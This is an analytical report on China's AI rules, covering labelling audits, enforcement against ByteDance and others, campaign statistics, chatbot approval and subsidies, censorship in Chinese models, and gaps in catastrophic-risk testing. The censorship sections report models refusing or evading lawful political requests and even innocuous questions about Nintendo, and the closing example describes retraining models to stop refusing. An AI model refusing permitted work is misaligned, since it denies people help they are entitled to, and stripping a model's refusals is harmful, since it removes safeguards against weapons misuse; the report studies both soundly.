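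Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader audit after the European rules began to apply. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded images and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms and waited a day. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram labelled 82 percent, YouTube 63 percent, TikTok 59 percent and X 41 percent. Of the 17 files they used, 15 carried signals that free checking tools could find, so the platforms often failed to act on marks that were present.

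The platforms also removed most of the original signals from the uploaded files. Only the signals that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read survived. Google's signal is a watermark, the type of mark that China leaves optional.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also included videos and images from Chinese tools. Files from Kling, a generator made by the Chinese company Kuaishou, carried both metadata and a visible watermark, but the platforms labelled only one of seven uploads. They labelled three of four from HappyHorse, another Chinese tool. Incompatible formats may explain some of the failures. Meta, Google and other Western companies use a metadata field from IPTC to identify AI images, according to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements*. China has defined its own field, described in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification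 methods for AI generated synthetic image content* (2025), which a Western platform will miss if it checks only for IPTC's.

For the second part of the audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 real posts, mostly on sensitive subjects such as war and elections, and examined 500 by hand. Only 33 percent of the deepfakes they identified carried a label from the platform, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample was small, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about what counted as a deepfake. But unlike the checks in China, this method produces a rate that others can test and compare. The upload test would be simple to repeat on Douyin or Rednote, although it would require accounts with verified identities.

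### A duty to detect with no pass mark

GB 45438-2025 specifies how tall a label's letters must be but not how much unlabelled AI content a platform must find. Article 6 makes this gap worse because a platform has to mark suspected content only if it "detects" traces of AI. On a literal reading, a platform with a poor detector has fewer posts to label and can miss most AI content without breaking that clause. The CAC could still argue that such a platform neglected its general duties, but it has no required detection rate to hold the platform to.

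The standards committee TC260 published six practice guides in August 2025. One of them outlines a framework for detecting AI content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). OCPL describes the detection guidance as non-binding and vague. The European code of practice on Article 50 discusses error rates and false positives, but OCPL found no numerical thresholds there either.

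Qian doubts that a fixed standard is the answer. Perfect detection is probably impossible, and pressure to achieve it would lead platforms to accuse more innocent people. Qian suggests that regulators should aim to keep AI-enabled disinformation at a tolerable level and adjust that level through periodic campaigns. This approach is flexible and may well be what the CAC already does. But a company can't know in advance what the agency will tolerate, and outsiders can't tell whether a campaign has improved labelling or only removed many posts.

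China's refusal tests for chatbots already set two opposing limits. A labelling test could likewise set a minimum share of AI content that a platform must catch and a maximum share of human work that it may wrongly flag. Without the second limit, a platform could pass by flagging everything.

Inspectors would need to upload a mix of real and generated material of known origin, including partly edited images and files that had lost their metadata. They would also need to keep replacing this material, because a detector that works on content from last year's generators may fail on content from a new one.

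## Whom did regulators punish, and how?

Most of the penalties Chinese regulators have announced fell on people who post on social media, whose accounts were restricted or closed by the platforms. Companies that skipped labels or security assessments usually received a warning and an order to fix the problem, and some had their apps removed from app stores. Regulators have rarely announced fines for breaking the AI rules, and they gave no amounts in the published AI cases. Enforcement also started slowly. The first national action against a group of apps for missing labels seems to have come in November 2025, almost three years after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect.

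### Few cases in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, police in the north-western province of Gansu announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong over a fake news story claiming that a train crash had killed nine construction workers. Fortune (2023) described the case as one of the first enforcement actions under the deep synthesis rules. Hong had used ChatGPT to turn elements of popular news stories into several versions of the same false report. He posted them from accounts he had acquired, and the differences between the versions helped him get past the platform's check for duplicates.

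According to International Business Times' *China Arrests Man For Using ChatGPT To Generate Fake News*, the charge was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". This general criminal offence carries up to five years in prison, or ten in the most serious cases. Police had used it against online rumours long before 2023, so the case shows little about what the new rules added.

App stores had a larger effect that year. Shen reports in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* that Apple removed the apps from its Chinese store on 1 August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. Gizmodo quotes Apple's message to the developer of one of them, OpenCat. Apple wrote that deep synthesis services needed permits, including a licence from the industry ministry, and that ChatGPT did not have them. The Deep Synthesis Provisions create no such licence, so Apple may have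 meant a general telecoms licence or may have been cautious. The developers lost access to Chinese iPhone users without any regulator announcing a penalty.

In the first half of 2024, the CAC and its local offices punished several website operators for giving people in China access to ChatGPT and similar services. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* describes a small studio in Chongqing that ran more than ten websites. The local office found that it had offered ChatGPT without a security assessment, summoned its representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately. Tech Edition also names the operators of an AI writing site and a gaming site. None of these small intermediaries had built the model they offered.

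Some observers concluded that China was barely applying its law. *China's Deep Fake Law Is Fake*, published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications, called the law's application "patchy", but its main evidence was a set of videos that the law didn't cover. In the videos, AI-generated news presenters commented on American politics. Graphika, a company that studies online disinformation, had linked the videos to an operation aligned with the Chinese state. It found them in late 2022, before the provisions took effect, and the provisions cover services in China, not propaganda aimed at Americans. The article also mentions fines of up to $14,500, which match the draft rules but not the final ones.

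The conclusion is more consistent with the domestic record than the evidence given for it is. Regulators published very few cases against companies in those two years, and the known cases were mostly about access to a foreign chatbot. But the CAC was already testing models before launch, and it could keep a service offline without opening a case.

### Labels enter the record in 2025

The CAC runs its national clean-up campaigns under the name Qinglang, roughly "clean and bright". In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI. OCPL reports that the campaign cleared 960,000 items in two months, including much besides unlabelled AI content. The CAC also uses such campaigns to look for services that have skipped filing or assessment, and for sellers of tools that remove labels.

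On 16 September 2025, two weeks after the Labelling Measures took effect, the agency published ten "typical cases", a format it uses to show companies what it will punish. One involved a Zhejiang technology company and the security assessment in the deep synthesis rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*.

Impersonation caused the next public outcry. That November, merchants used AI copies of the actress Wen Zhengrong's face and voice to sell different products in three simultaneous early-morning broadcasts. *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (Jiang, 2025) reports that platforms punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonating public figures.

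On 25 November 2025 the CAC acted against the services themselves. It summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps (MLex, *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules*, 2025), gave them deadlines, and had apps removed from stores or shut down. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law firm newsletter, lists the faults. Some AI services had left out visible labels, especially from exported files, or had omitted or misplaced the metadata. Some platforms had not checked uploads for metadata, had not put notices beside AI content, or had given users no way to declare it.

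An inspector can find most of these faults by using an app for a few minutes and opening a downloaded file. The list doesn't include failing to detect too many unlabelled videos, which would be much harder to prove because the rules set no minimum detection rate.

The Shanghai office published more detail about its own campaign that month. It had local app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI in breach of the rules, and it followed up with 26 websites it had told to take down AI functions. It penalised three websites that refused to correct their problems. These were its first penalties under the Interim Measures, which had been in force for more than two years. Another five sites had skipped the security assessment or offered to ghostwrite academic papers. Because they were first-time offenders, the office told them to remove the functions and helped them with filing, but did not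 penalise them.

Shanghai's approach is lenient towards companies that cooperate. It gives them a reason to fix a problem quickly once officials find it, but less reason to fix it beforehand.

### The action against ByteDance

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that inspections had found labelling failures in three ByteDance products:

- Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut;
- Maoxiang, or Catbox, an app in which users create virtual characters and interact with them;
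- Jimeng AI, or Dreamina, which generates images and videos.

*China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC found the apps had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. According to TechNode, the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labelling Measures. It probably cited the Cybersecurity Law, a national law, because the Labelling Measures rank too low to create penalties.

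Local cyberspace offices summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the failures and issued warnings. They also acted against the staff responsible, but the statement gave no details (Chen and Cash, 2026, *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*). None of the press accounts mentions a fine or a suspension, or names the article of the Cybersecurity Law that ByteDance broke.

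Both the finding and the list of penalties are brief. The reports don't specify whether the visible labels, the metadata or both were missing, or how many files the inspectors had checked. OCPL later described Jimeng AI as still offering paying users output without visible watermarks. If that description was current, the CAC had probably not objected to the paid tier itself.

The action is therefore of limited use to other companies as a precedent. It shows that the CAC will publicly name a large firm over labels, but not which designs failed or how large the penalty was. The publicity may have been the heaviest part of the penalty, since the CAC usually withholds company names in its lists of typical cases.

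### What the campaign totals count

The table sets out the main national totals. A dash marks a figure missing from the reports.

| Announced | Target | Items removed | Accounts punished | Products, sites or apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Misuse of AI, over two months | 960,000 | – | – |
| November 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures | 8,700 | 11,000 | – |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 | 13,421 | – |
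| May 2026 | Accounts that comment on news and society | – | 98,000 | – |
| July 2026 | Misuse of AI applications | 6 million | – | 14,000 |
| September 2026 | Misuse of AI applications, second phase | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |

The February figures come closest to a count of labelling violations. TechNode (2026) describes accounts that had published AI content without disclosing it, but the violations also included invented incidents and the impersonation of public figures, which would have been unlawful even with a label.

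The May total of 98,000 cases covers several offences, according to MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026). Some account holders had failed to label AI content, but others had not cited sources for news or had passed off staged scenes as real. The CAC did not give a figure for each offence. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, instead attributes all 98,000 cases to missing AI labels.

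The September total probably covers only the second phase of the campaign, although the CAC's notice of 2 September 2026 describes it as cumulative and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presents it as the result of the campaign so far. In July, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) had already reported more than 6 million items and 14,000 products from what appears to be the same campaign, and a cumulative total can't fall. If the September figures do cover only the second phase, the campaign removed more than 11 million items in all.

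The notice gives seven groups of examples, and six of them concern social media accounts:

- absurd AI remakes of classic novels;
- fake disasters and other false information;
- face and voice swaps of public figures;
- violent or vulgar content;
- disturbing videos of or for children;
- promotion of software that runs accounts automatically.

Only the seventh group concerns AI products. Their chatbot characters had produced sexual material or other content harmful to minors. Missing labels are not a separate group. The notice lists warnings, fines, removal from stores and closure as possible measures against companies that refused to correct such problems, but it does not specify which company received which measure.

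The notice describes the accounts as dealt with "according to law and agreement". The agreement is the platform's contract with its users, so a platform can close an account under its own terms without a formal decision from the regulator. This makes it possible to punish tens of thousands of accounts in a few months. The published totals therefore mix official penalties with moderation by private companies.

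### A mini-program and a reseller

The CAC's notice of 15 September 2026 lists ten cases from across the country, two of them about AI. It doesn't name the companies, but it describes what they did wrong more precisely than the ByteDance statement does.

A Sichuan company ran a mini-program, a small app that opens inside WeChat, for AI conversations and image generation. The company had put no visible labels on its output or on the files that users exported, and had added no metadata labels to its files. It had also skipped the security assessment. The regulator cited the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the Labelling Measures and the 2018 assessment regulations, and ordered the company to take the mini-program offline.

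A Jiangsu company had two websites that worked as an "API relay station". They offered chat and question-answering by connecting to several large models through APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use another. The company had not carried out the required security assessment. The local office issued a warning under the Interim Measures and the 2018 regulations and ordered the company to correct the problem.

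*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) draws practical lessons from both cases. A company should check exported files and metadata as well as the words on the screen. A company that only resells access to other firms' models can't assume that those firms have met all the obligations. HexCode adds that the Jiangsu case doesn't mean every product that calls a model needs its own assessment. Whether a product needs one depends on how the company offers the service and which filing route applies.

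The Sichuan company's mini-program was closed, while the ByteDance operators apparently received only warnings and orders. The regulator may have been harsher because the Sichuan company had also skipped its assessment, or because closing a mini-program affects few people, whereas closing Jianying would have disrupted very many users. Two cases are too few to show whether large companies receive milder treatment.

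The notice's other eight cases, which concerned cybersecurity and personal data, provide a more useful comparison. Six of them ended in fines, and in two of those the local office also fined the manager directly responsible. Neither AI case led to a fine. The eight cases rested on national laws that set fines, while the AI rules set none. The CAC can also use such laws against AI companies, as it did with ByteDance, but it announced no fine in that case either.

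The Jiangsu case also helps explain the action against ByteDance's staff. The Chinese wording (责令其改正、从严处理责任人) most naturally means the office ordered the company to correct the problem and deal strictly with the person responsible. English accounts of the ByteDance case describe penalties on individuals, but these may likewise have been internal company discipline.

### Regulators, police and courts

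The CAC and its local offices deal mainly with AI services, platforms and app stores. The police deal mainly with individuals who spread false information. OCPL notes that the police run their own series of campaigns, Jingwang ("cleaning the web"). Courts decide claims between private parties. The broadcasting regulator has acted against AI alterations of classic films and television series, and has also run competitions for AI-generated work.

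In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of online rumours that had harmed businesses. Several involved AI, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). A man in Henan made a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Another man, in Jiangsu, falsely claimed that a carmaker's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. A label on the Henan video might have prevented some of the harm, but no labelling rule addresses the Jiangsu rumour. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

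These bodies' responsibilities overlap. In September 2025, the law firm Merits & Tree listed a police penalty on an AI company that had processed sensitive personal information without first assessing the impact. The CAC can refer suspected crimes to the police, as it did in one of the September 2026 cases, where an employee had hidden malicious code in an app. But OCPL found the general procedure for such referrals unclear, and researchers from the police ministry have also noted the overlap. A user who posts an unlabelled fake could face a closed account, a police penalty or both.

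The person harmed can also sue. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had made AI videos about a dead livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been pressured to broadcast for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation. The court held that users must check AI-generated content before publishing it, and considered that the defendant had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources. It ordered an apology and compensation.

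Under the ruling, a claimant can cite a missing label as evidence that the user acted carelessly, even if no regulator fines the user for it.

Platforms can be liable too. In December 2025 the Supreme People's Court publicised a case about videos that combined a child's portrait and personal details with sexual rumours. The court held the platform jointly liable with the user because the videos were "obviously identifiable" as unlawful and the platform had failed to screen for them promptly. The platform had to compensate the child for mental distress and pay the family's legal costs. Bird & Bird's summary of the case doesn't mention AI, but the court's reasoning would apply equally to a deepfake.

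Neither ruling decides when the company behind a generative tool must pay damages for what a user makes with it. Disputes over such companies' conduct have reached the courts, and Merits & Tree lists an unfair competition case before the Hangzhou Intermediate Court. The Interim Measures treat providers as the producers of generated content, which should help claimants, but the Beijing court held the person who published the videos responsible for checking them.

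### Did punishment deter anyone?

Regulators and platforms removed 960,000 items in 2025 and 5.61 million in one phase of the 2026 campaign, but these totals don't show whether compliance improved or worsened. A total rises when more people break the rules, but also when platforms search harder or the CAC counts more kinds of violation.

OCPL tries to give the figures some scale by comparing the 960,000 items with the more than 130 million videos that people upload to the Chinese internet every day. Over two months, that would be about 7.8 billion videos, or roughly 8,000 for every item removed. The comparison makes the campaign look tiny, but the ratio is only indicative:

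- The items removed probably included text and images, and some may have been online for years.
- Most of the uploads were presumably ordinary videos that broke no rule.
- Many items were unlawful for reasons unrelated to labels.

A different denominator changes the result considerably. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025. That averages about 330 million every two months, or roughly 350 for every item removed. This is still a poor measure, because many of those clips were lawful and some were never posted. Nobody knows the number of unlawful or unlabelled AI posts, which would be the useful denominator.

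Several rounds of punishment probably had a limited deterrent effect at best, since unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find in June 2026. But nobody measured how common they were, so they could have become less common since the informal check in February.

Shanghai officials checked the same 26 websites twice, which is a better kind of test. The newsletter's summary is unclear about whether the three websites that the office penalised for refusing to comply were among the 26. If they were, about one in nine had ignored the first order. Even a good result would only show that websites obey an order addressed to them, not that other companies comply because they have heard about it.

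Several commentators think periodic campaigns are enough. In China Daily, a state newspaper, the Chinese lawyer Li Ya argued that targeted campaigns are important because AI develops faster than legislation. Xu Hao, another Chinese lawyer, called the recent campaigns effective. The article supports this with the number of products and items removed, which again measures enforcement effort rather than results.

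Qian's case for tolerating some evasion is stronger, because it relies on repeated campaigns to remind companies and users that regulators are watching. The dates lend this some support, since a company that waited out one campaign would soon have faced another. The CAC announced national actions involving AI labels in November 2025 and in February, April and May 2026, and its campaign against misuse of AI applications ran into September.

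Frequent campaigns deter only people who expect to be caught and to lose something when they are. A large company has good reason to comply, since inspectors can test its products at any time and a suspension would be expensive. The owner of a small website may reasonably expect regulators to respond to a first offence by ordering the removal of a function and helping with the paperwork. Someone who posts fakes from accounts acquired for the purpose may treat the loss of an account as a minor business cost. Campaigns are therefore probably better at making known companies add labels than at stopping the people who most want to remove them.

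The CAC could test this without revealing how it chooses its targets. It could check a random sample of apps and posts before each campaign, repeat the check three months later, and publish both compliance rates. If compliance rose during the campaign and fell afterwards, the agency would know it needed steadier inspections or heavier penalties.

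## How did providers change their products and launches?

Besides adding labels, Chinese AI companies waited for the authorities to accept their chatbots before releasing them to the public, and limited what the chatbots would discuss. Many also sell to businesses or launch products abroad, but there is little evidence that they do so because of the rules.

### The first approved chatbots

Late on 30 August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, the authorities cleared the first group of chatbots for public release. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023) lists eight developers, five in Beijing (Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin Group, Zhipu AI, Baichuan and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences) and three in Shanghai (SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai AI Laboratory). TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted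 permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) counts 11 and adds that Alibaba, though not on the list, had reportedly also completed its filing.

Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone that same night. Since 16 March, only invited users had been able to use it. *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (Cabral, 2023) reports that the waiting list had grown to about 1.2 million before Baidu stopped disclosing the figure.

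Companies found other uses for their models while they waited. Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023) describes how Baidu built Ernie into its search engine and other products. ByteDance began an external test of its chatbot Doubao on 17 August. Zhipu AI had already open-sourced a smaller chat model, ChatGLM-6B. Companies therefore had to wait for full public launches, but they could still develop models and let others download them.

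The review was shorter than Baidu's five and a half months of restricted access, because the CAC published its draft rules only in April and the final version in July, and Baidu was still improving the model. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, expected the public launch to bring in a lot of user feedback that would help the company improve Ernie faster. Companies still awaiting approval had to do without that feedback. Investors may have expected a longer wait. BNN Bloomberg (2023) quotes an analyst who called Baidu's approval a "positive surprise", and the company's shares rose by as much as 4.8 percent.

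### How long is the delay?

Qian estimates that a review usually takes two to five months for a company that has developed or fine-tuned its own model, and two to three months for one that deploys an existing model unchanged. She doesn't show how she calculated these ranges, and nobody can reproduce them from the published lists alone because the entries don't include application dates. The repeated rounds of testing that lawyers described to Bit Wise would explain why some reviews take much longer than others.

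A start-up that finishes its first chatbot on 1 March and applies immediately could open it to the public between the start of May and the start of August, by Qian's estimate. It couldn't apply earlier because, according to Qian, developers must finish a model before they submit it.

This delay probably matters most for a company's first product. Because one filing can cover a family of models, an established developer may be able to update its chatbot while a newcomer is still waiting to launch.

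### Business customers and foreign markets

The Interim Measures exempt services that are not open to the public, which gives companies a reason to sell to businesses. In August 2023, BNN Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies were building AI into their cloud platforms because business products faced less scrutiny. A year later, Bit Wise suggested that more companies might turn to business customers, or launch abroad while they waited for approval in China.

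In Qian's data, almost all the leading developers divided their filed products fairly evenly between businesses and consumers, so the data don't show a general move towards business customers. The true share of business products is probably higher, because a tool made for a single client never appears in the filings. One company, 01.AI, however, moved from consumer products to business services in early 2025, mainly helping clients use DeepSeek's models. The timing suggests that DeepSeek's success influenced this decision more than the filing rules did.

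The table shows how much support each claim about launches has.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Companies held back chatbots until approval | Press reports of launches within hours of approval | Strong for August 2023 |
| Reviews take two to five months | Qian's estimate | Plausible, but the calculation is unpublished |
| Officials ask for several rounds of changes | Bit Wise's interviews with lawyers | First-hand, but from an unknown number of people |
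| The rules pushed companies towards business customers | One press report and the legal exemption | Weak |
| The rules led companies to launch abroad first | A possibility that Bit Wise raised | No data |

A researcher could test the last claim by comparing when companies released the same product in China and abroad. A long gap would not prove that the review caused it, since a company might launch abroad first because it expects to earn more there.

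### Paid to file

Local governments have encouraged providers to file by paying them. Shenzhen awards up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file one. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan (about $286,000) in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025. Qian found that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces and municipalities offered one-time payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing.

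Some governments also subsidise development itself. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan (about $7.1 million) for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes. Other governments give vouchers for computing power. These sums can be large compared with the cost of a model. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 to rent the computing power used to train its M1 model, which is less than Xuhui's maximum reward for one filing.

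Pi and colleagues therefore regard the filing system as partly an instrument of industrial policy. The payments may well improve compliance by giving small companies that would have ignored the rules a reason to learn them. But they also attract filings for products that have few users or never needed to be filed. The total number of filings doesn't show how many companies would have filed without the money.

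Subsidies make the number of filings an even less reliable measure of innovation. A lightly adapted copy of an open model adds one filing, the same as an original model that took years to develop. A company may also choose its location to get the subsidy. Local governments then cite the number of models in their area as a sign of innovation, although they paid for some of the growth.

The richest places tend to offer the largest rewards, but they also have the most engineers and technology companies, so a simple comparison between cities can't isolate the effect of the rewards. A better test would be whether filings in Xuhui rose faster after it increased its rewards than filings in similar districts that left theirs unchanged.

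### What Chinese models won't discuss

Political restrictions are the best-measured difference between Chinese models and others. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

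Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu scored.

Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than government pressure. If Chinese training data were the whole cause, switching to English should have removed most of the gap between Chinese and American models, but that gap remained much larger than the gap between languages. It was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't explain all of it.

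Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the Interim Measures caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the measures took effect and refused least among the Chinese models. This could suggest that the measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may explain its openness. Chinese internet companies also had censorship duties long before 2023, so even if government pressure clearly caused refusals, the new measures might not be the reason.

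*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled design. The requests asked for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and differed only in the place names and the word for the government. A model that was merely cautious about politics should have treated all versions alike. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

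| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, produced a detailed plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city. It declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user towards official channels. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

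The American models were more cautious about China too, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause. Training data may be another. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers found answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus favoured Beijing more when the questions were in Chinese rather than English. Chinese state media can influence a foreign model through its training data without any regulator contacting the developer.

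The restriction goes beyond refusals. In Liu and colleagues' test, 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

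How much restriction a study finds depends heavily on its questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered many subjects and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight Chinese models made 23,736 attempts at questions about company reports, and the final data contained 18 refusals. Most users with ordinary questions will rarely see a refusal, but some refusals are strange. Kimi K2.6, used through its native route, refused six questions about Nintendo, whose annual report contained nothing politically sensitive.

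### In the model or in the service?

A company can restrict a chatbot by training the model to avoid a subject or by putting filters around the model in its own app or website. Copies of the model that people download keep the trained restrictions but not the filters. Liu and colleagues could not distinguish between the two methods, but other researchers have found evidence of both.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines, so no DeepSeek filter could affect its answers. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly, after discarding any that American models treated as harmful. In 97 percent of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock pro-government statement. In the rest, it openly refused. DeepSeek had evidently built these responses into the model.

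Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused only 13 of the same prompts. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had selected prompts that R1 blocked, but it still shows that Chinese developers don't all train the same restrictions into their models. Alibaba may rely more on filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's hosted Qwen3 Max returned server errors for sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter stopped the prompts before they reached the model.

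Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, looked for such filters directly. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba, and examined the data passing between each service and the user's browser. They found that services blocked some questions on arrival, some web searches and some finished answers. Sometimes the model's nearly complete answer reached the user's computer, but the service never displayed it.

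DeepSeek appears to use both methods. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1 about 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. Twelve questions, or 1.9 percent, returned only an error message or a blank. For another 72, about 11 percent, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This second measure is crude, since an answer can discuss a topic without using those keywords, but none of the 20 unrelated topics they also tested produced either result.

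The filing process gives companies reasons to use both training and filters. Officials test a model with and without the company's additional controls, so filters alone may not be enough to pass. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a company that relied on training alone would risk an unacceptable answer after launch.

### Did the rules hold back Chinese AI?

When the Interim Measures took effect, some scholars expected them to slow the industry. In *A Red Flag?*, Abiri and Huang (2023) argued that China's leaders probably intended this, for domestic political reasons. They welcomed the caution because it might ease an international race to develop AI with too few safeguards.

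China's AI industry kept advancing. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 performed comparably to the most advanced American models in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models also became a common base for other companies' products. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. It scored 93.1 percent on one mathematics test, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5, but 40.0 percent on a test of cybersecurity skills, where GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. Moonshot has since released newer versions.

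These models show that a country can require approval for public chatbots and still produce very capable AI. Chinese developers might have advanced faster without the requirement, though the remaining gap with American models in late 2025 doesn't prove that the rules did harm.

American chip controls are another possible explanation for that gap. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, nine months before the CAC finished the Interim Measures. Singer and Sheehan think the early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. By 2025 the chip shortage seemed more serious, and it may have delayed DeepSeek's next model.

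But the government helped developers by subsidizing them and blocking ChatGPT, so they did not have to compete with it at home. The rules also exempted work on models that were not open to the public, so they were likely to delay products more than research.

The government's priorities also changed. Singer and Sheehan argue that China tightens control when its leaders feel technologically strong and the economy is healthy, and loosens it when they feel behind and need growth. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

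| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deep synthesis |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI and a push to catch up |
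| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Labelling rules alongside a drive to spread AI through the economy |

This account explains why the CAC retreated from its April 2023 draft. Chinese scholars publicly proposed changes, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly for them. China's main economic planning agency also gained influence over AI policy and signed the final measures directly after the CAC. A government that wanted to slow generative AI would have had little reason to make these concessions, so this account fits the final text better than Abiri and Huang's.

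The pattern Singer and Sheehan identified is less useful for prediction, because they found it in hindsight from only a few periods, and since 2025 confidence and growth have pointed toward different policies. Regulators have enforced labelling more actively and written rules for AI companions, but they have also cleared more services each month and let many products use the lighter application registration.

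The shifts in policy also make the effect of the rules harder to measure. China softened its approach to generative AI just as it began trying to catch up with the United States and as American chip controls began to have an effect. A researcher who compared Chinese AI before and after July 2023 would be measuring the combined effect of all three changes.

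## Does the Chinese system test for catastrophic risks?

No published Chinese requirement makes a company test whether its model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or whether it could escape human control. Officials test public chatbots before launch with their own secret questions, some of which may concern weapons. But the published standard for filing covers what a model says rather than what it can do. Chinese authorities have described catastrophic risks in growing detail since 2024, mainly in guidance that companies can legally ignore.

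In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) also conclude that current measures mostly address harmful content and security failures. They use "catastrophe" to mean an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

### A refusal is not an inability

Among the 31 risks in the filing standard, terrorism is probably the closest to a catastrophic risk. A company could add a question about making nerve gas to its test bank, and the model would score well by refusing to answer. That result would show how the model responds to a plain request, but not whether it could give correct instructions.

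Suppose two models are asked 50 questions about chemical weapons. Model A refuses all of them, while Model B answers every one but gets the chemistry wrong each time. A gets a perfect score on a content test and B fails. But if both developers publish their models and someone retrains them to stop refusing, A may provide working instructions while B remains useless. A test of dangerous capabilities would have identified A as the greater risk.

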